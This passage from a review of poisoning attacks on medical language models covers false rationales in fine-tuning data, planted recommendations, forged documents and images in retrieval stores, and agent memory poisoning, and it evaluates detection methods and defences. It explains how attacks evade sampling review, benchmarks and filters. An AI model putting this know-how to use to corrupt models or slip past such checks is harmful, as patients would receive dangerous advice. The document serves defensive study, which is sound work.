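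In only 17 of 680 cases, the model's reasoning mentioned the conflict and went back and forth over which problem to solve, so open self-correction explains little of the gap. More often, the model reasoned about the wrong problem and then answered the right one. Foerster and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate the false reasoning with the marker that opens the thought section, and its normal reasoning with the marker that opens the answer. Their training data encouraged this, since every poisoned thought preceded a correct answer.

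One variant supports that explanation. When the training data also gave wrong final answers for the last link, 84% of the model's answers on that link were poisoned, against an average of 14% on the two links whose training answers stayed correct. Xie and colleagues suggest that a medical attack could be stealthier if it paired false rationales with correct answers. On this evidence, such an attack might corrupt what the model writes about fever much more than the option it chooses. A false rationale paired with a matching wrong answer wouldn't have that limitation.

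The poisoned items were still hard to find by inspection. The researchers used a reasoning model to search the training data for logical inconsistencies, but it wrongly flagged 43.9% of the clean items because sound reasoning often contains false starts.

### Altered reasoning that affects other tasks

Chaudhari and colleagues also kept every question and final answer correct, yet they changed the model's answers far more often. They altered 10 of 1,000 reasoning examples, all on organic chemistry, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the set. They then asked the model 100 new questions on each target topic and counted the responses that showed the planted behaviour.

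| Planted behaviour | Topic of the test questions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending an invented textbook | Chemistry study materials | 79% |
| A false rule about which molecules are aromatic | Organic chemistry | 43% |
| Recommending one company's privacy software | Online privacy | 69% |
| Overstating the anonymity such software gives | Online privacy | 22% |

The original model never showed any of these behaviours. In a separate programming test, 200 altered items among 20,000 made the model import an unverified software library in 98% of its answers to the target requests.

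The altered chemistry rationales explicitly mentioned privacy tools, so the success on privacy questions is less surprising than "transfer" from chemistry suggests. The model learned from text about privacy inside items labelled as chemistry. A reviewer who samples only the items labelled as privacy would miss that text, just as one who samples only the items labelled as fever in a medical set would miss false reasoning about fever in other items. A random sample of 50 items from the whole set would contain one of the ten altered items about 40% of the time.

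False concepts succeeded much less often than recommendations. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that a false concept has to compete with correct knowledge from pretraining, while a recommendation can simply be added to an otherwise sound answer. This may also explain why their attack worked better than that of Foerster and colleagues, who tried to replace a problem the model could already solve. In a medical model, it would then be easier to plant a preference for one brand of fever medicine than the false belief that aspirin is safe for a child with chickenpox.

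Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and the model still made the recommendations about 80% of the time whatever the length of its chain of thought. The false concept appeared 12 percentage points less often as the token limit rose from 512 to 2,048, but returned at 4,096 and above. Further fine-tuning on clean reasoning examples lowered the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%. On a 3-billion-parameter model, preference training with DPO lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%, but also cut the model's MATH-500 score from 63.8% to 51.2%.

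The poisoned 14B model also scored at least ten points higher than the original on mathematics tests, and higher by a smaller margin on science in one case. These gains came from the reasoning examples as a whole, and the scores hardly changed with the amount of poison. A developer who accepts any public reasoning dataset that improves benchmark results would have accepted this one.

### What carries over to larger medical models

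Xie and colleagues lacked the hardware to test models above 4 billion weights, and no 2026 study appears to have planted false medical rationales in the fine-tuning data of a larger model. The nearest medical evidence is Yang and colleagues' vaccine experiment, which included much larger models. Its harmful answers came with justifications, but they promoted a single recommendation instead of damaging a whole topic. Other recent studies introduce the falsehood when the model is asked a question. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) tests ways of handling poisoned evidence, and *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) finds that asserting an answer without support steers medical reasoning more than presenting fabricated evidence does.

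Size alone is unlikely to protect a medical model. The attack by Chaudhari and colleagues succeeded more often on 7B and 14B models than on smaller ones, and the fever poison affected the 4B model but not the 1.7B one. The results on inflammation and false concepts suggest that better medical knowledge may help against false claims. It would help less against an added recommendation that doesn't contradict anything the model has learned.

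Larger models also pick up faulty reasoning from ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on medical rationales from a stronger teacher model, with no attacker involved. Its accuracy on MedQA, by majority vote over 64 attempts, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, but the share of its written reasoning steps that a judging model marked as wrong also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. The error rate rose from 31.5% to 37.9% in the 14B model and from 22.8% to 30.6% in the 32B model. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source also found a higher error rate after training, 40.7% compared with 27.4% before, and an error rate of 2.4% for the teacher.

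The effect was not universal, since the reasoning steps of Mistral-7B, a weaker model, improved. The error percentages also depend on which model judges the steps, so the change is more informative than the level. Even on questions the 8B model answered correctly both before and after training, its step error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. If a developer fine-tunes the next model on those rationales because their answers are correct, the new training data will include the errors.

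Ordinary fine-tuning can damage clinical judgement too. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version. In 10 of 34 cases that the original had judged correctly, the fine-tuned version changed its assessment of urgency when the same case was written in colloquial language. False steps in a model's explanations are therefore weak evidence of poisoning on their own, and so is a loss of clinical judgement.

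## False evidence in retrieval sources

An attacker can make a hospital's assistant give bad advice without altering the model, by adding a forged paediatric guideline to the documents the assistant searches. When a parent asks about a feverish child with chickenpox, the search retrieves the forgery and the language model repeats its advice to give aspirin. Because the model's weights haven't changed, the bad advice stops once the hospital removes the document from the store and the search index, as long as no copy remains elsewhere.

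An attacker must be able to place a document where the system searches, but doesn't need access to the training data or the model file. How hard it is to place the document depends on the source.

| Source | Who can add a document | What stands in the way | How the hospital ends the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web search | Anyone who can publish a page or edit a public one | The search engine's ranking and spam controls | It blocks the site, because it can't delete the page |
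| Public literature | Anyone who can get a paper into a journal, preprint server or index | Editorial review, which varies widely | It excludes the paper from its own copy |
| Closed hospital library | Staff, contractors, suppliers and automated feeds | The hospital's own approval process | It deletes the document and updates the index |

### Two conditions for a planted document

Research on this attack largely starts from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which sets out two conditions a planted text must meet. The search has to fetch it (the retrieval condition), and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it (the generation condition).

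The retrieval condition follows from how the search ranks passages. For a question *Q* and a passage *T*, it computes

S(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*))

where *f* and *g* are the conversions into numbers, Sim measures closeness and the *k* highest-scoring passages go to the model. A planted passage therefore competes only with the best genuine passages on the same question, however many millions of other documents the store contains.

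Zou and colleagues tested three stores of general knowledge, two from Wikipedia and one from web pages, each holding 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. For each of 100 questions per store, they chose a wrong answer and planted five texts supporting it. The simulated attacker could not read the store or query the language model, and in the main black-box test also had no access to the search model. In that test, PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions for the three stores. GPT-4 did so for 97%, 93% and 92%.

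Their comparisons on one of the Wikipedia stores show why both conditions matter. The system fetched five passages per question, so the middle column gives the share of the model's evidence that came from the attacker.

| Planted text | Share of fetched passages | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the question but contains no false answer | 100% | 3% |
| Commands the model to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
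| States the false answer, with no attempt to improve its ranking | 48% | 69% |
| Meets both conditions | 96% | 97% |

The third row matters most for a hospital. Plain false text succeeded in more than two-thirds of cases on this store, in all cases on the other Wikipedia store and in 57% of cases on the web store. A person who writes a convincing false article may not need technical skill. The command succeeded slightly less often than plain false text on this store.

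### Why five passages among millions were enough

The five planted texts made up only about 0.0002% of the 2.7 million in the store, but they filled nearly all five places in the model's input, so the model had almost no genuine evidence to compare them with. When Zou and colleagues let the system fetch more than five passages, genuine texts took the extra places and the success rate fell. It also fell when they planted fewer texts.

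These results therefore don't show what happens when one forged guideline appears beside four genuine ones. They also come from short factual questions, such as who runs a company, and the system answered only 70% to 83% of them correctly before the attack. False evidence may change a model's answer more easily when the correct fact was rare in its training data than when it appeared there thousands of times.

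Some variations weakened the attack without stopping it. It succeeded 73% to 87% of the time against two designs that assess the fetched passages before using them. Against an agent, a system that searches in several steps and reasons between them, it succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three sets of questions. When the researchers reworded the questions after planting the texts, success was still 87%, 93% and 79%, so the attacker has to know what the parent will ask but doesn't have to predict the exact words.

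### What later attacks changed

Later attacks use fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than existing attacks. *ToxicRAG* (September 2026) also uses a single document, presented as an update to existing knowledge rather than as an instruction. This disguise suits medicine, where newer guidelines are supposed to override older ones. The paper also examines how well the attack works when the system retrieves more passages, which weakened the original attack.

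Other work does not assume that the attacker knows the question. Xu and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker groups many likely questions and plants a small set of texts to cover them all. In others, the attacker generates likely questions by imitating different kinds of user. Some attackers alter documents that are already relevant instead of adding new ones. Counting documents would not reveal such a change, but comparing file hashes would. Xu and colleagues also point out that many defences look for unusual text, while newer attacks use fluent text that fits the collection.

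An attacker can also combine planted documents with a doctored prompt template that users copy from elsewhere. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *AIP*, studied templates of the kind people share online. A doctored template looked helpful and worked normally on most subjects, but it steered the search towards planted documents when the question concerned a chosen topic. The attack succeeded in up to 95.23% of cases across tests on three document stores, one of them medical. The researchers had adapted the stores to suit their templates, which may have made the attack easier. A hospital that lets staff paste in templates should still review them, because a test without the template might rarely retrieve the planted documents.

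### A medical benchmark with seven kinds of poison

*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, published in October 2026, measures the generation condition in medicine. Its benchmark contains 4,445 poisoned items, made up of 2,641 false evidence passages and 1,804 false chains of reasoning. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from MedQA and the harder MedReason, then had Kimi-k2.5, a Chinese LLM, write one misleading text for each item.

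The researchers first piloted possible kinds of attack and kept seven that reliably produced subtle errors. Every text then had to pass three filters. One checked its structure and medical terms, another used a model to confirm that it contained a plausible error, and the last required the error to be rated subtle in at least two of three model judgements.

A medically trained reviewer who had not helped build the benchmark then read 196 of the accepted texts, 28 of each kind. The reviewer rated each text from 0 to 2 on three criteria: its medical plausibility, how hard the error was to spot, and how strongly it supported a wrong answer. Of these texts, 93.9% scored at least 1 on every criterion, and 33.2% scored 2 on every criterion. The top scores were spread unevenly across the kinds, as the last column of the table shows.

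| Kind of poison | What is wrong with it | Top score on all three questions |
|---|---|---|
| *False evidence* | | |
| Outdated guideline | Presents superseded advice as current | 0% |
| Look-alike disease | Points to a clinically similar disease | 67.9% |
| Reversed contraindication | Reverses whether a treatment is suitable | 92.9% |
| Selective support | Favours a wrong option by selecting what to mention | 71.4% |
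| *False reasoning* | | |
| Plausible but wrong | Reaches a wrong option through believable steps | 0% |
| Premature conclusion | Settles too early on a wrong option | 0% |
| Excessive checking | Starts near the right answer, then abandons it | 0% |

A guideline recommending aspirin for a child with chickenpox would be a reversed contraindication, the kind of false text the reviewer found hardest to spot. The reviewer had the correct answer available, unlike a librarian approving a new document. The exact percentages are uncertain because there was only one reviewer and 28 texts of each kind.

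In systems that simply used the text, false evidence cut accuracy from 85.7% to 33.3%, and false reasoning cut it from 86.2% to 59.1%. These drops mean that false evidence overturned at least 61% of the answers that had been correct, and false reasoning at least 31%.

Those figures don't show that false evidence is inherently about twice as harmful as false reasoning, because the two groups used different questions and the reviewer found the errors in the reasoning easier to spot. The wording of the prompt also matters. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, received false evidence with a warning that the evidence might be unsafe, its accuracy on the MedQA items fell from 86.4% to 54.7%. False reasoning without that warning caused a similar drop, from 88.7% to 60.4%.

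The experiment also skipped the search, because the researchers handed each poisoned text straight to the model. In a working system the damage depends on how often the search fetches the poison. If *r* is the share of questions for which it does, and the other answers stay the same, the benchmark's figures give

accuracy = 85.7 − 52.4*r*

At *r* = 1%, overall accuracy falls by only half a point, which a general examination would probably not detect. If that 1% consists of questions about aspirin in children, most of the answers to those questions may be wrong.

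The benchmark's filters selected subtle errors, so the average false web page should do less damage than the benchmark's texts. But the reviewer judged that 13 of the 196 texts actually supported the correct answer, and such texts make the measured damage smaller than it would be if every text were misleading.

The false chains of reasoning reach the model only when it answers the question, so they are not rationale poisoning, which changes the model's weights.

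### Images and reports

Some medical systems retrieve images as well as text. Given a new chest X-ray, such a system can find similar X-rays and pass their reports to the model. An attacker can then plant an image paired with a false report.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, simulated a store that accepts periodic updates from users or automated feeds. Their attack, MedThreatRAG, contaminated 15% or 35% of the store with false reports, synthetic X-rays or both, including images paired with reports that contradicted them. The table gives F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical model that reads images, on questions from two collections of chest X-rays.

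| Retrieval store | IU-Xray | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 58.0 | 88.4 |
| Clean | 79.0 | 91.5 |
| 15% false text | 60.4 | 92.6 |
| 15% false images | 71.1 | 85.8 |
| 15% both | 59.3 | 81.0 |
| 35% false text | 53.7 | 86.3 |
| 35% false images | 67.2 | 84.2 |
| 35% both | 51.4 | 74.9 |

On IU-Xray, combining false text and false images removed nearly all the benefit of retrieval at 15% poison, and at 35% the model did worse than with no retrieval. False text alone did nearly as much damage. On MIMIC-CXR, the combination did much more harm than either part alone. The score with 15% false text was slightly above the clean score, so differences of about a point mean little.

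These doses are very large for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. In a store of 10,000 cases, 15% is 1,500 planted items. Zuo and colleagues write that a single planted item can steer the output, but they give no figures for an attack that small. The paper's tables are more reliable than its text, which at one point reports LLaVA-Med's precision under attack, 47.08, as its F1 score.

An attack called M3Att used far less poison, planting 40 image-report pairs, less than 1% of each store. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the vaccine experiment, describe it in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). They assumed that the attacker doesn't know the questions but has a sample of similar images. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a few typical images can stand in for most future ones. The team made small changes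 to the planted images to make them more likely to be retrieved, and altered the accompanying reports.

The experiments covered five models and five datasets, two of chest X-rays and three of tissue samples. With false evidence in the retrieval source, performance was on average 8.78% lower than with clean retrieval. The table shows the results for true-or-false questions about chest X-rays, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

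| Model and dataset | No retrieval | Clean store | Poisoned store, all questions | Poisoned store, only questions that fetched poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, IU-Xray | 67.4% | 89.6% | 77.9% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o, MIMIC-CXR | 24.0% | 37.8% | 36.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5, IU-Xray | 88.3% | 93.9% | 92.0% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5, MIMIC-CXR | 61.3% | 73.2% | 63.5% | 50.0% |

In all four rows, the models scored higher on average with the poisoned store than with no retrieval, but they scored lower on the questions where retrieval returned a planted item. A hospital that compares only average scores could conclude that retrieval helps and miss the harm to some patients.

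The columns are not perfectly comparable because the clean scores are averages over several search models, the fourth column uses only one of them, and the last column covers a different selection of questions. GPT-5's score fell less than GPT-4o's on IU-Xray but about as much on MIMIC-CXR, so using a stronger model did not reliably protect against false evidence.

These tests also passed only one retrieved item to the model. When a planted item ranked first, the model saw no competing evidence, as in the original attack on text.

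### Why blunt errors may fail

Yang, Zheng and colleagues argue that obvious medical falsehoods are ineffective as poison. When a retrieved report contradicts the large amount of medicine that current models have learned, they may refuse to answer or silently correct the error. A very slight change to the report avoids this but may also leave the diagnosis unchanged.

They therefore altered points on which clinicians can reasonably disagree, such as how severe a finding is, which of two similar-looking diseases explains it and how urgently the patient needs follow-up. The model should be less likely to reject a report that describes an abnormality as moderate than one that names an impossible disease. By this argument, it might reject a bare claim that aspirin is safe for a child with chickenpox, because warnings about Reye's syndrome are common in medical text.

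The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. The team removed the image changes and the false reports in separate tests and found that both contributed to the attack, but did not compare blunt and subtle errors using the same images. Their attack usually did more damage than an older one designed for text, but the two also differed in how they got their material retrieved.

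Whether a model corrects an error probably depends on how well it knows the fact and what else is in its context, and not simply on whether the error is one of fact or opinion. In the October benchmark, the reviewer rated nearly all the texts with reversed contraindications as hard to spot, though such reversals are often plain factual errors. The models tested by Zou and colleagues accepted blunt falsehoods when every passage agreed. A hospital should therefore expect a model to correct fewer errors about rare drugs, recent changes in guidance and individual patients, which it can't know well from training.

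### Knowledge graphs built from abstracts

Software often builds the links in a knowledge graph from published abstracts, so someone who publishes a false abstract may be able to add a false link without access to the graph.

In 2024, J. Yang and colleagues described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* how they contaminated a medical graph with LLM-written abstracts. Their paper came before most of the recent work on graph-based retrieval. Xu and colleagues now list several attacks that manipulate the evidence or the chains of links in a retrieval graph, including one that also makes answers based on the graph worse in general.

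In a graph, the two conditions are that the extraction software turns the false sentence into a link, and that the link then ranks highly enough for the system to use it. A clinician might distrust a three-patient report from an unknown journal, but those details are lost, along with the abstract's tone, methods and authorship, in a graph that stores only "drug A treats disease B". If the graph also records the source and the number of supporting papers for each link, reviewers can check them.

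### Stored memory in agents that use health records

An agent's memory of earlier tasks is a retrieval source that its ordinary users may be able to write to. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) examines an agent that answers questions about electronic health records. Doctors, nurses and other staff share its memory, because one person's queries can help with another's. In the simulated attack, a user uses a series of interactions to make the agent save a record that swaps one patient's identifier for another's. A later question about the first patient can return the second patient's data.

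Every medical statement in such an answer can be true, because the laboratory result may be genuine and correctly interpreted but belong to someone else. A reviewer who checks the answer against a textbook would find nothing wrong, so the check also has to include the patient's identifier.

The method comes from an earlier attack called MINJA, in which the attacker can only send queries and has no direct access to the memory. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that MINJA got its malicious records stored in 98.2% of attempts and achieved its goal in 76.8%. These are overall averages, so they are only a rough guide to how the attack would perform on health records. Still, they show that a hospital can't treat memory as safe just because users lack permission to edit it.

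The error can also survive after the hospital deletes the planted record, if the agent has used that record to answer later requests and saved the answers. The hospital would then have to trace everything derived from the record or restore the memory from a date before it was planted.

### Whether a curated private library removes the risk

A private library protects best against outsiders. Someone who can only publish web pages cannot add documents to a library that holds only what the hospital has chosen. The hospital can also record who approved each addition.

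Few libraries stay that closed. Zuo and colleagues modelled theirs on systems that accept regular contributions, and *Medusa* (2025) notes that medical collections often include partly curated or crowd-sourced material. (*Medusa*'s attack alters the image in the user's question, not the library, so it isn't data poisoning.) A nightly feed of new abstracts reconnects the library to the public literature, and a shared memory lets every user add to what the assistant searches.

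Keeping a store's contents secret gives limited protection, since Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded without their reading the store. They name an insider as the route into a private database but did not test this. In all the experiments described here on stores of documents or images, researchers put the poison directly into the collection, so none measures how often a forged document would get past a hospital's approval process.

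Curating a small library makes it harder to get a false document in, but it may also increase the effect of each one that does, because there are fewer other passages to retrieve. Suppose the assistant fetches five passages and the library has only two on aspirin in children. A planted third would almost certainly reach the model. On the open web, it would have to outrank hundreds of others.

Approval also depends on what the reviewer checks. The audit of the October benchmark suggests that reading for medical plausibility would miss many reversed contraindications. Comparing a guideline with the copy on the issuing body's website would expose a forgery, however well written. That comparison would not catch a fraudulent paper in a real journal or a genuine guideline that has gone out of date.

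Switching retrieval off would remove the exposure but make answers less accurate. In *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 48.1% of PubMedQA questions correctly without the relevant abstract and 69.7% with it. A hospital that keeps retrieval and relies on its library being private should list every person, supplier and feed that can add to the library, including the assistant if it saves its own work there.

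## Which tests reveal poison, and which miss it

Once a hospital knows who can add to its document store, fine-tuning set and base model, it has to find out whether anyone has misused that access. An assessor would normally check the data first and the model's answers last, because a false item is easiest to remove before a model has learned from it. The table lists the checks in that order.

| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
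|---|---|---|
| Data provenance and review | Unknown contributors, altered files, answers that contradict an official key | False claims in genuine papers; poison in an undisclosed pretraining corpus |
| Inspection of the trained model | A file that someone changed after release; a heavily poisoned adapter | Light poisoning; poison in a model with no clean version to compare |
| Topic-level testing | False knowledge, damaged reasoning and repeated bad advice on the chosen topics | Topics nobody chose; backdoors with an unknown trigger |
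| Screening of retrieved documents | False evidence | Anything stored in the weights |
| Screening of outputs | False statements from any entry point | Harmful advice that contains no false statement |

### Data provenance and review

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) summarises two sets of guidance on keeping records. FUTURE-AI, a guideline by more than 100 experts, asks developers to document the training data, the model's design and later updates so that outsiders can audit them. The World Health Organization also recommends incident reporting and a way to withdraw a model. Such records show where an item came from, but they can't be used to tell whether it is true.

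Vendors of commercial models often don't disclose their training data or every change they make to a model. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, advise researchers who study such models to report the vendor's version string and the dates of use, and to keep transcripts or a frozen set of typical outputs where they can. A hospital could keep the same kinds of records as a baseline. If its assistant recommends aspirin for a feverish child, staff could check last month's saved answers to see whether the advice is new.

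Reading a random sample of training items works best when poison is common. Chaudhari and colleagues altered only ten of 1,000 reasoning examples. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a reviewer would have to read about 260 items, and would then have to notice that part of a rationale that looked sound was irrelevant. Scripts can check the whole set by comparing answers with an official key or flagging oddities such as an unusual number of answer options. An attacker who expects these checks can match the format of the real items and write new questions that have no official key.

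### Inspecting the trained model

Yang and colleagues looked for signs of poisoning in the adapters of Llama-3.3 70B. They fine-tuned the model on data in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the answers were harmful, then recorded the largest absolute value in each adapter table. These maxima tended to rise with the share of harmful answers, more clearly in the *B* tables than in the *A* tables.

The researchers acknowledge that without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a model's weights are unusually large. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model could create a baseline by training a second adapter on data it trusts, with the same settings. A hospital that downloads a finished model usually can't do this. The lowest poisoned share in the experiment was 50%, so the results give little guidance about a contractor who poisons 5% of a set. Unpoisoned data that greatly changes a model's behaviour might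 also enlarge the weights.

Yang and colleagues also tried to repair the model by replacing each adapter weight *x* with *x*(1 − *αe*<sup>−*x*</sup>), where *α* is a small constant. The attack's success on X-ray recommendations fell from 100% to 72%, but the drop was smaller on tasks where the attack was stronger. They intended the formula to shrink large weights more than small ones, but it shrinks all weights well below 1 by nearly the same proportion, between 0.2% and 1.6% at the settings they tried. The large drop for X-ray recommendations is surprising for so small a change, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

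### Why overall benchmarks mislead

Public question sets, which most developers use to test a new medical model, can miss poisoning. Alber and colleagues' poisoned models matched clean ones on such sets, and Han and colleagues' edited models kept their performance on other biomedical tasks.

Yang and colleagues also report similar scores for clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o, but their figures only partly support this. The table shows the poisoned model's score minus the clean model's, in percentage points. The number in brackets is the size of that gap in standard errors, calculated from their published standard errors and assuming the two scores are independent.

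| Task poisoned | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | −3.1 (1.9) | −3.7 (3.7) | −2.0 (0.9) |
| Drug choice | −0.6 (0.4) | −1.3 (1.4) | −6.5 (3.1) |
| Diagnostic tests | +1.3 (0.8) | +0.3 (0.4) | +2.7 (1.3) |

Two of the nine gaps exceed three standard errors. If poisoning had no effect, the chance of seeing even one gap that large among nine comparisons would be only about 2%. The vaccine and drug models therefore probably lost some general ability.

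An assessor without a clean version of the drug model might still have missed the poisoning. The poisoned model scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, just below the 61.6% to 67.7% scored by the three clean models, which differed only in the task they had learned. The poisoned vaccine model's 69.9% on MedMCQA stands out more, because the lowest clean score was 72.4%. The poisoned models were trained only on harmful answers, and a lightly poisoned model would probably show smaller losses.

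Benchmark scores also poorly predicted how much harm a model would do. The model that ordered unnecessary tests scored slightly above its clean counterpart on all three question sets but recommended an MRI scan for 97% of patients.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If poison affects only one topic, the change in the overall score is

overall change = share of questions on the topic × change on the topic

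Fever questions made up 183 of the 3,426 questions in Xie and colleagues' test, or 5.3%. If the score on fever questions alone fell by 8.2 points, the overall score would fall by 0.4 points, less than one standard error even on a test this large. A single false claim about aspirin might affect one question or none.

Patil and colleagues give further reasons to treat benchmark scores as a rough screen at most. Leading models now score close to the maximum on questions modeled on medical licensing exams, and some of those questions may have been in the models' training data. A drop in the overall score is still worth investigating, because some of Xie and colleagues' poisoned models lost several points across all topics.

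### Testing one topic at a time

A topic-level test asks enough questions about one subject to detect a change there. For two models that answer separate sets of questions, the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and *n* is the number of questions for each model. For the fall on fever from 79.8% to 71.6%, this gives 7.85 × 0.3645 / 0.0067, or about 425 questions. With the 183 that Xie and colleagues had, the chance of detecting a true fall of that size was only about 45%. Detecting a fall half as large would take about 1,600 questions.

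A test needs fewer questions if both models answer the same ones and the assessor compares their results question by question. The number needed depends on how often one model is right and the other is wrong. It is about 170 if that happens on 15% of questions and about 290 if it happens on 25%. The assessor should therefore keep the result for every question, not only the total.

Repeated bad advice is much easier to detect than a general loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues' poisoned GPT-4o recommended the dangerous drug combination for about 60% of patients, so a test using five suitable patient notes would have had about a 99% chance of revealing it at least once. It is harder to know which advice to test for. A hospital can't test every drug and disease, so it makes sense to begin with topics where a wrong answer could kill someone and the training data probably included little correct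 text, such as rarely used medicines for children.

The form of the question also affects what a test reveals. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models preferred the right capital city but failed a game that required them to use it. A test of the aspirin fact should therefore include cases that never mention Reye's syndrome, such as a parent asking what to give a child with chickenpox and a fever.

### Rewording questions and looking for triggers

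An ordinary topic test misses a backdoor unless a question happens to contain the trigger. An assessor can run the same cases with and without suspicious strings from the training data and compare the answers, but nobody can try every possible string.

Rewording the input is a broader test, because poisoned behaviour sometimes depends on the attacker's exact wording in training. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the prompts before giving them to the fine-tuned models. The attack success rate fell by an average of 42.7 points for the fine-tuned GPT-4o and 16.9 points for the fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B. A large difference between a model's answers to the original and reworded question would be a warning sign.

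An attacker can remove most of the inconsistency that rewording reveals by adding paraphrased prompts to the poisoned training data. After this was done, rewording the questions lowered the attack's success rate by only 10.5 points for GPT-4o and raised it by 1.1 points for Llama. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a model is clean, and inconsistent answers don't prove poisoning, since clean models also react to small changes in wording.

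### Screening retrieved documents

None of these model tests would find a forged guideline in the document store unless the search happened to fetch it. A hospital can instead place a filter between the search and the language model. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) built one in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It relies on a pattern in the texts from Zou and colleagues' attack, which repeat words from both the question and the attacker's chosen answer in order to rank highly and push that answer.

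Their filter, FilterRAG, first fetches more passages than the system needs. A small language model drafts an answer from each passage separately, and the filter then calculates

density = occurrences of words that match the question or draft answer / number of different words in the passage

The filter discards passages that score at or above a chosen threshold and sends the best remaining ones to the main model. It doesn't need access to the main model's weights, so it can work with commercial models. Edemacu and colleagues report accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned system.

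The threshold is hard to set, because planted texts get through if it is too high and the filter removes genuine ones if it is too low. A second version uses several measurements and a trained classifier, but it needs examples already labelled as clean or planted. Edemacu and colleagues used general question sets with five planted texts per question. In medicine, a genuine leaflet about aspirin and chickenpox would also repeat the words of a parent's question, so the filter might remove the best source and let through a forged guideline written in ordinary prose.

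Other defences leave the document in place and change how the model uses it. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* compared many of them, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the main model. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The averages and worst scores cover seven question sets: three ordinary, two with false evidence and two with false chains of reasoning.

| Method | MedQA items with false evidence | PubMedQA with genuine abstracts | Average of seven sets | Worst set |
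|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 86.4 | 48.1 | 75.0 | 48.1 |
| Plain retrieval | 54.7 | 69.7 | 56.4 | 21.7 |
| RobustRAG | 80.9 | 49.8 | 65.5 | 40.2 |
| Astute RAG | 91.1 | 54.8 | 76.3 | 54.8 |
| FaithfulRAG | 86.6 | 63.1 | 75.6 | 56.7 |
| InstructRAG | 91.1 | 72.2 | 78.0 | 54.6 |
| Med-TrustRouter | 88.1 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 69.2 |

Switching retrieval off avoids the false evidence but lowers the PubMedQA score by 21.6 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the questions need outside evidence. If the two sets in the table represented one system, plain retrieval would be more accurate on average than no retrieval until it fetched poison for about 40% of the questions. On ordinary MedQA questions, retrieval added only 1.3 points, so the break-even point would be about 4%. Both break-even figures assume that all errors are equally serious, but a hospital would consider some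 errors worse than others.

### How Med-TrustRouter chooses an answer

Med-TrustRouter, the paper's own method, produces five candidate answers to each question and selects one. The language model answers directly, answers from the retrieved passage, reviews any supplied chain of reasoning, and compares the passage with what it recalls. A separate judge model checks the direct answer using only the question.

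A small statistical model then estimates how likely each candidate is to be correct. It uses signals available when the question arrives, such as how far the candidates agree and whether the judge trusts the passage. Each candidate *a* receives the score

*s*(*a*) = [*μ*(*a*) − *μ*(direct)] − 0.25*σ*(*a*)

where *μ* is the estimated chance of being correct and *σ* the uncertainty of that estimate. The router keeps the direct answer unless the best candidate beats it by at least 0.02 and has an uncertainty of no more than 0.30. (A third limit, on the score itself, is looser.) Suppose the direct answer has a 70% chance of being correct with an uncertainty of 0.04, and the comparison with recalled knowledge has 78% with 0.08. Their scores are −0.01 and 0.06, so the router switches.

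The router skips the safety test if the judge marks the passage as trustworthy, and must then choose between the answer based on the passage and the review of the reasoning. Without this exception, the score on the worst set fell from 68.2% to 63.9% in a single run.

The router's average of 78.9% is hardly better than InstructRAG's 78.0%, and the paper treats that difference as within sampling noise. The router's main advantage is its worst-case score of 69.2%, but this depends on only two small sets, with 85 and 97 questions. InstructRAG scored higher than the router on all five sets that contained no false reasoning, and it needs only one language model call per question. A hospital whose library holds guidelines but no worked cases might therefore do better with InstructRAG.

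The router also turns some correct answers into wrong ones. On the harder questions with false evidence, it overturned eight of the 62 correct direct answers and repaired only four wrong ones. Across the four poisoned sets, it overturned between 4.0% and 12.9% of correct answers. It needs 5.8 model calls per question and costs about US$6.94 per 1,000 questions, compared with US$0.87 for direct answers. It also has to be trained first on questions with known answers.

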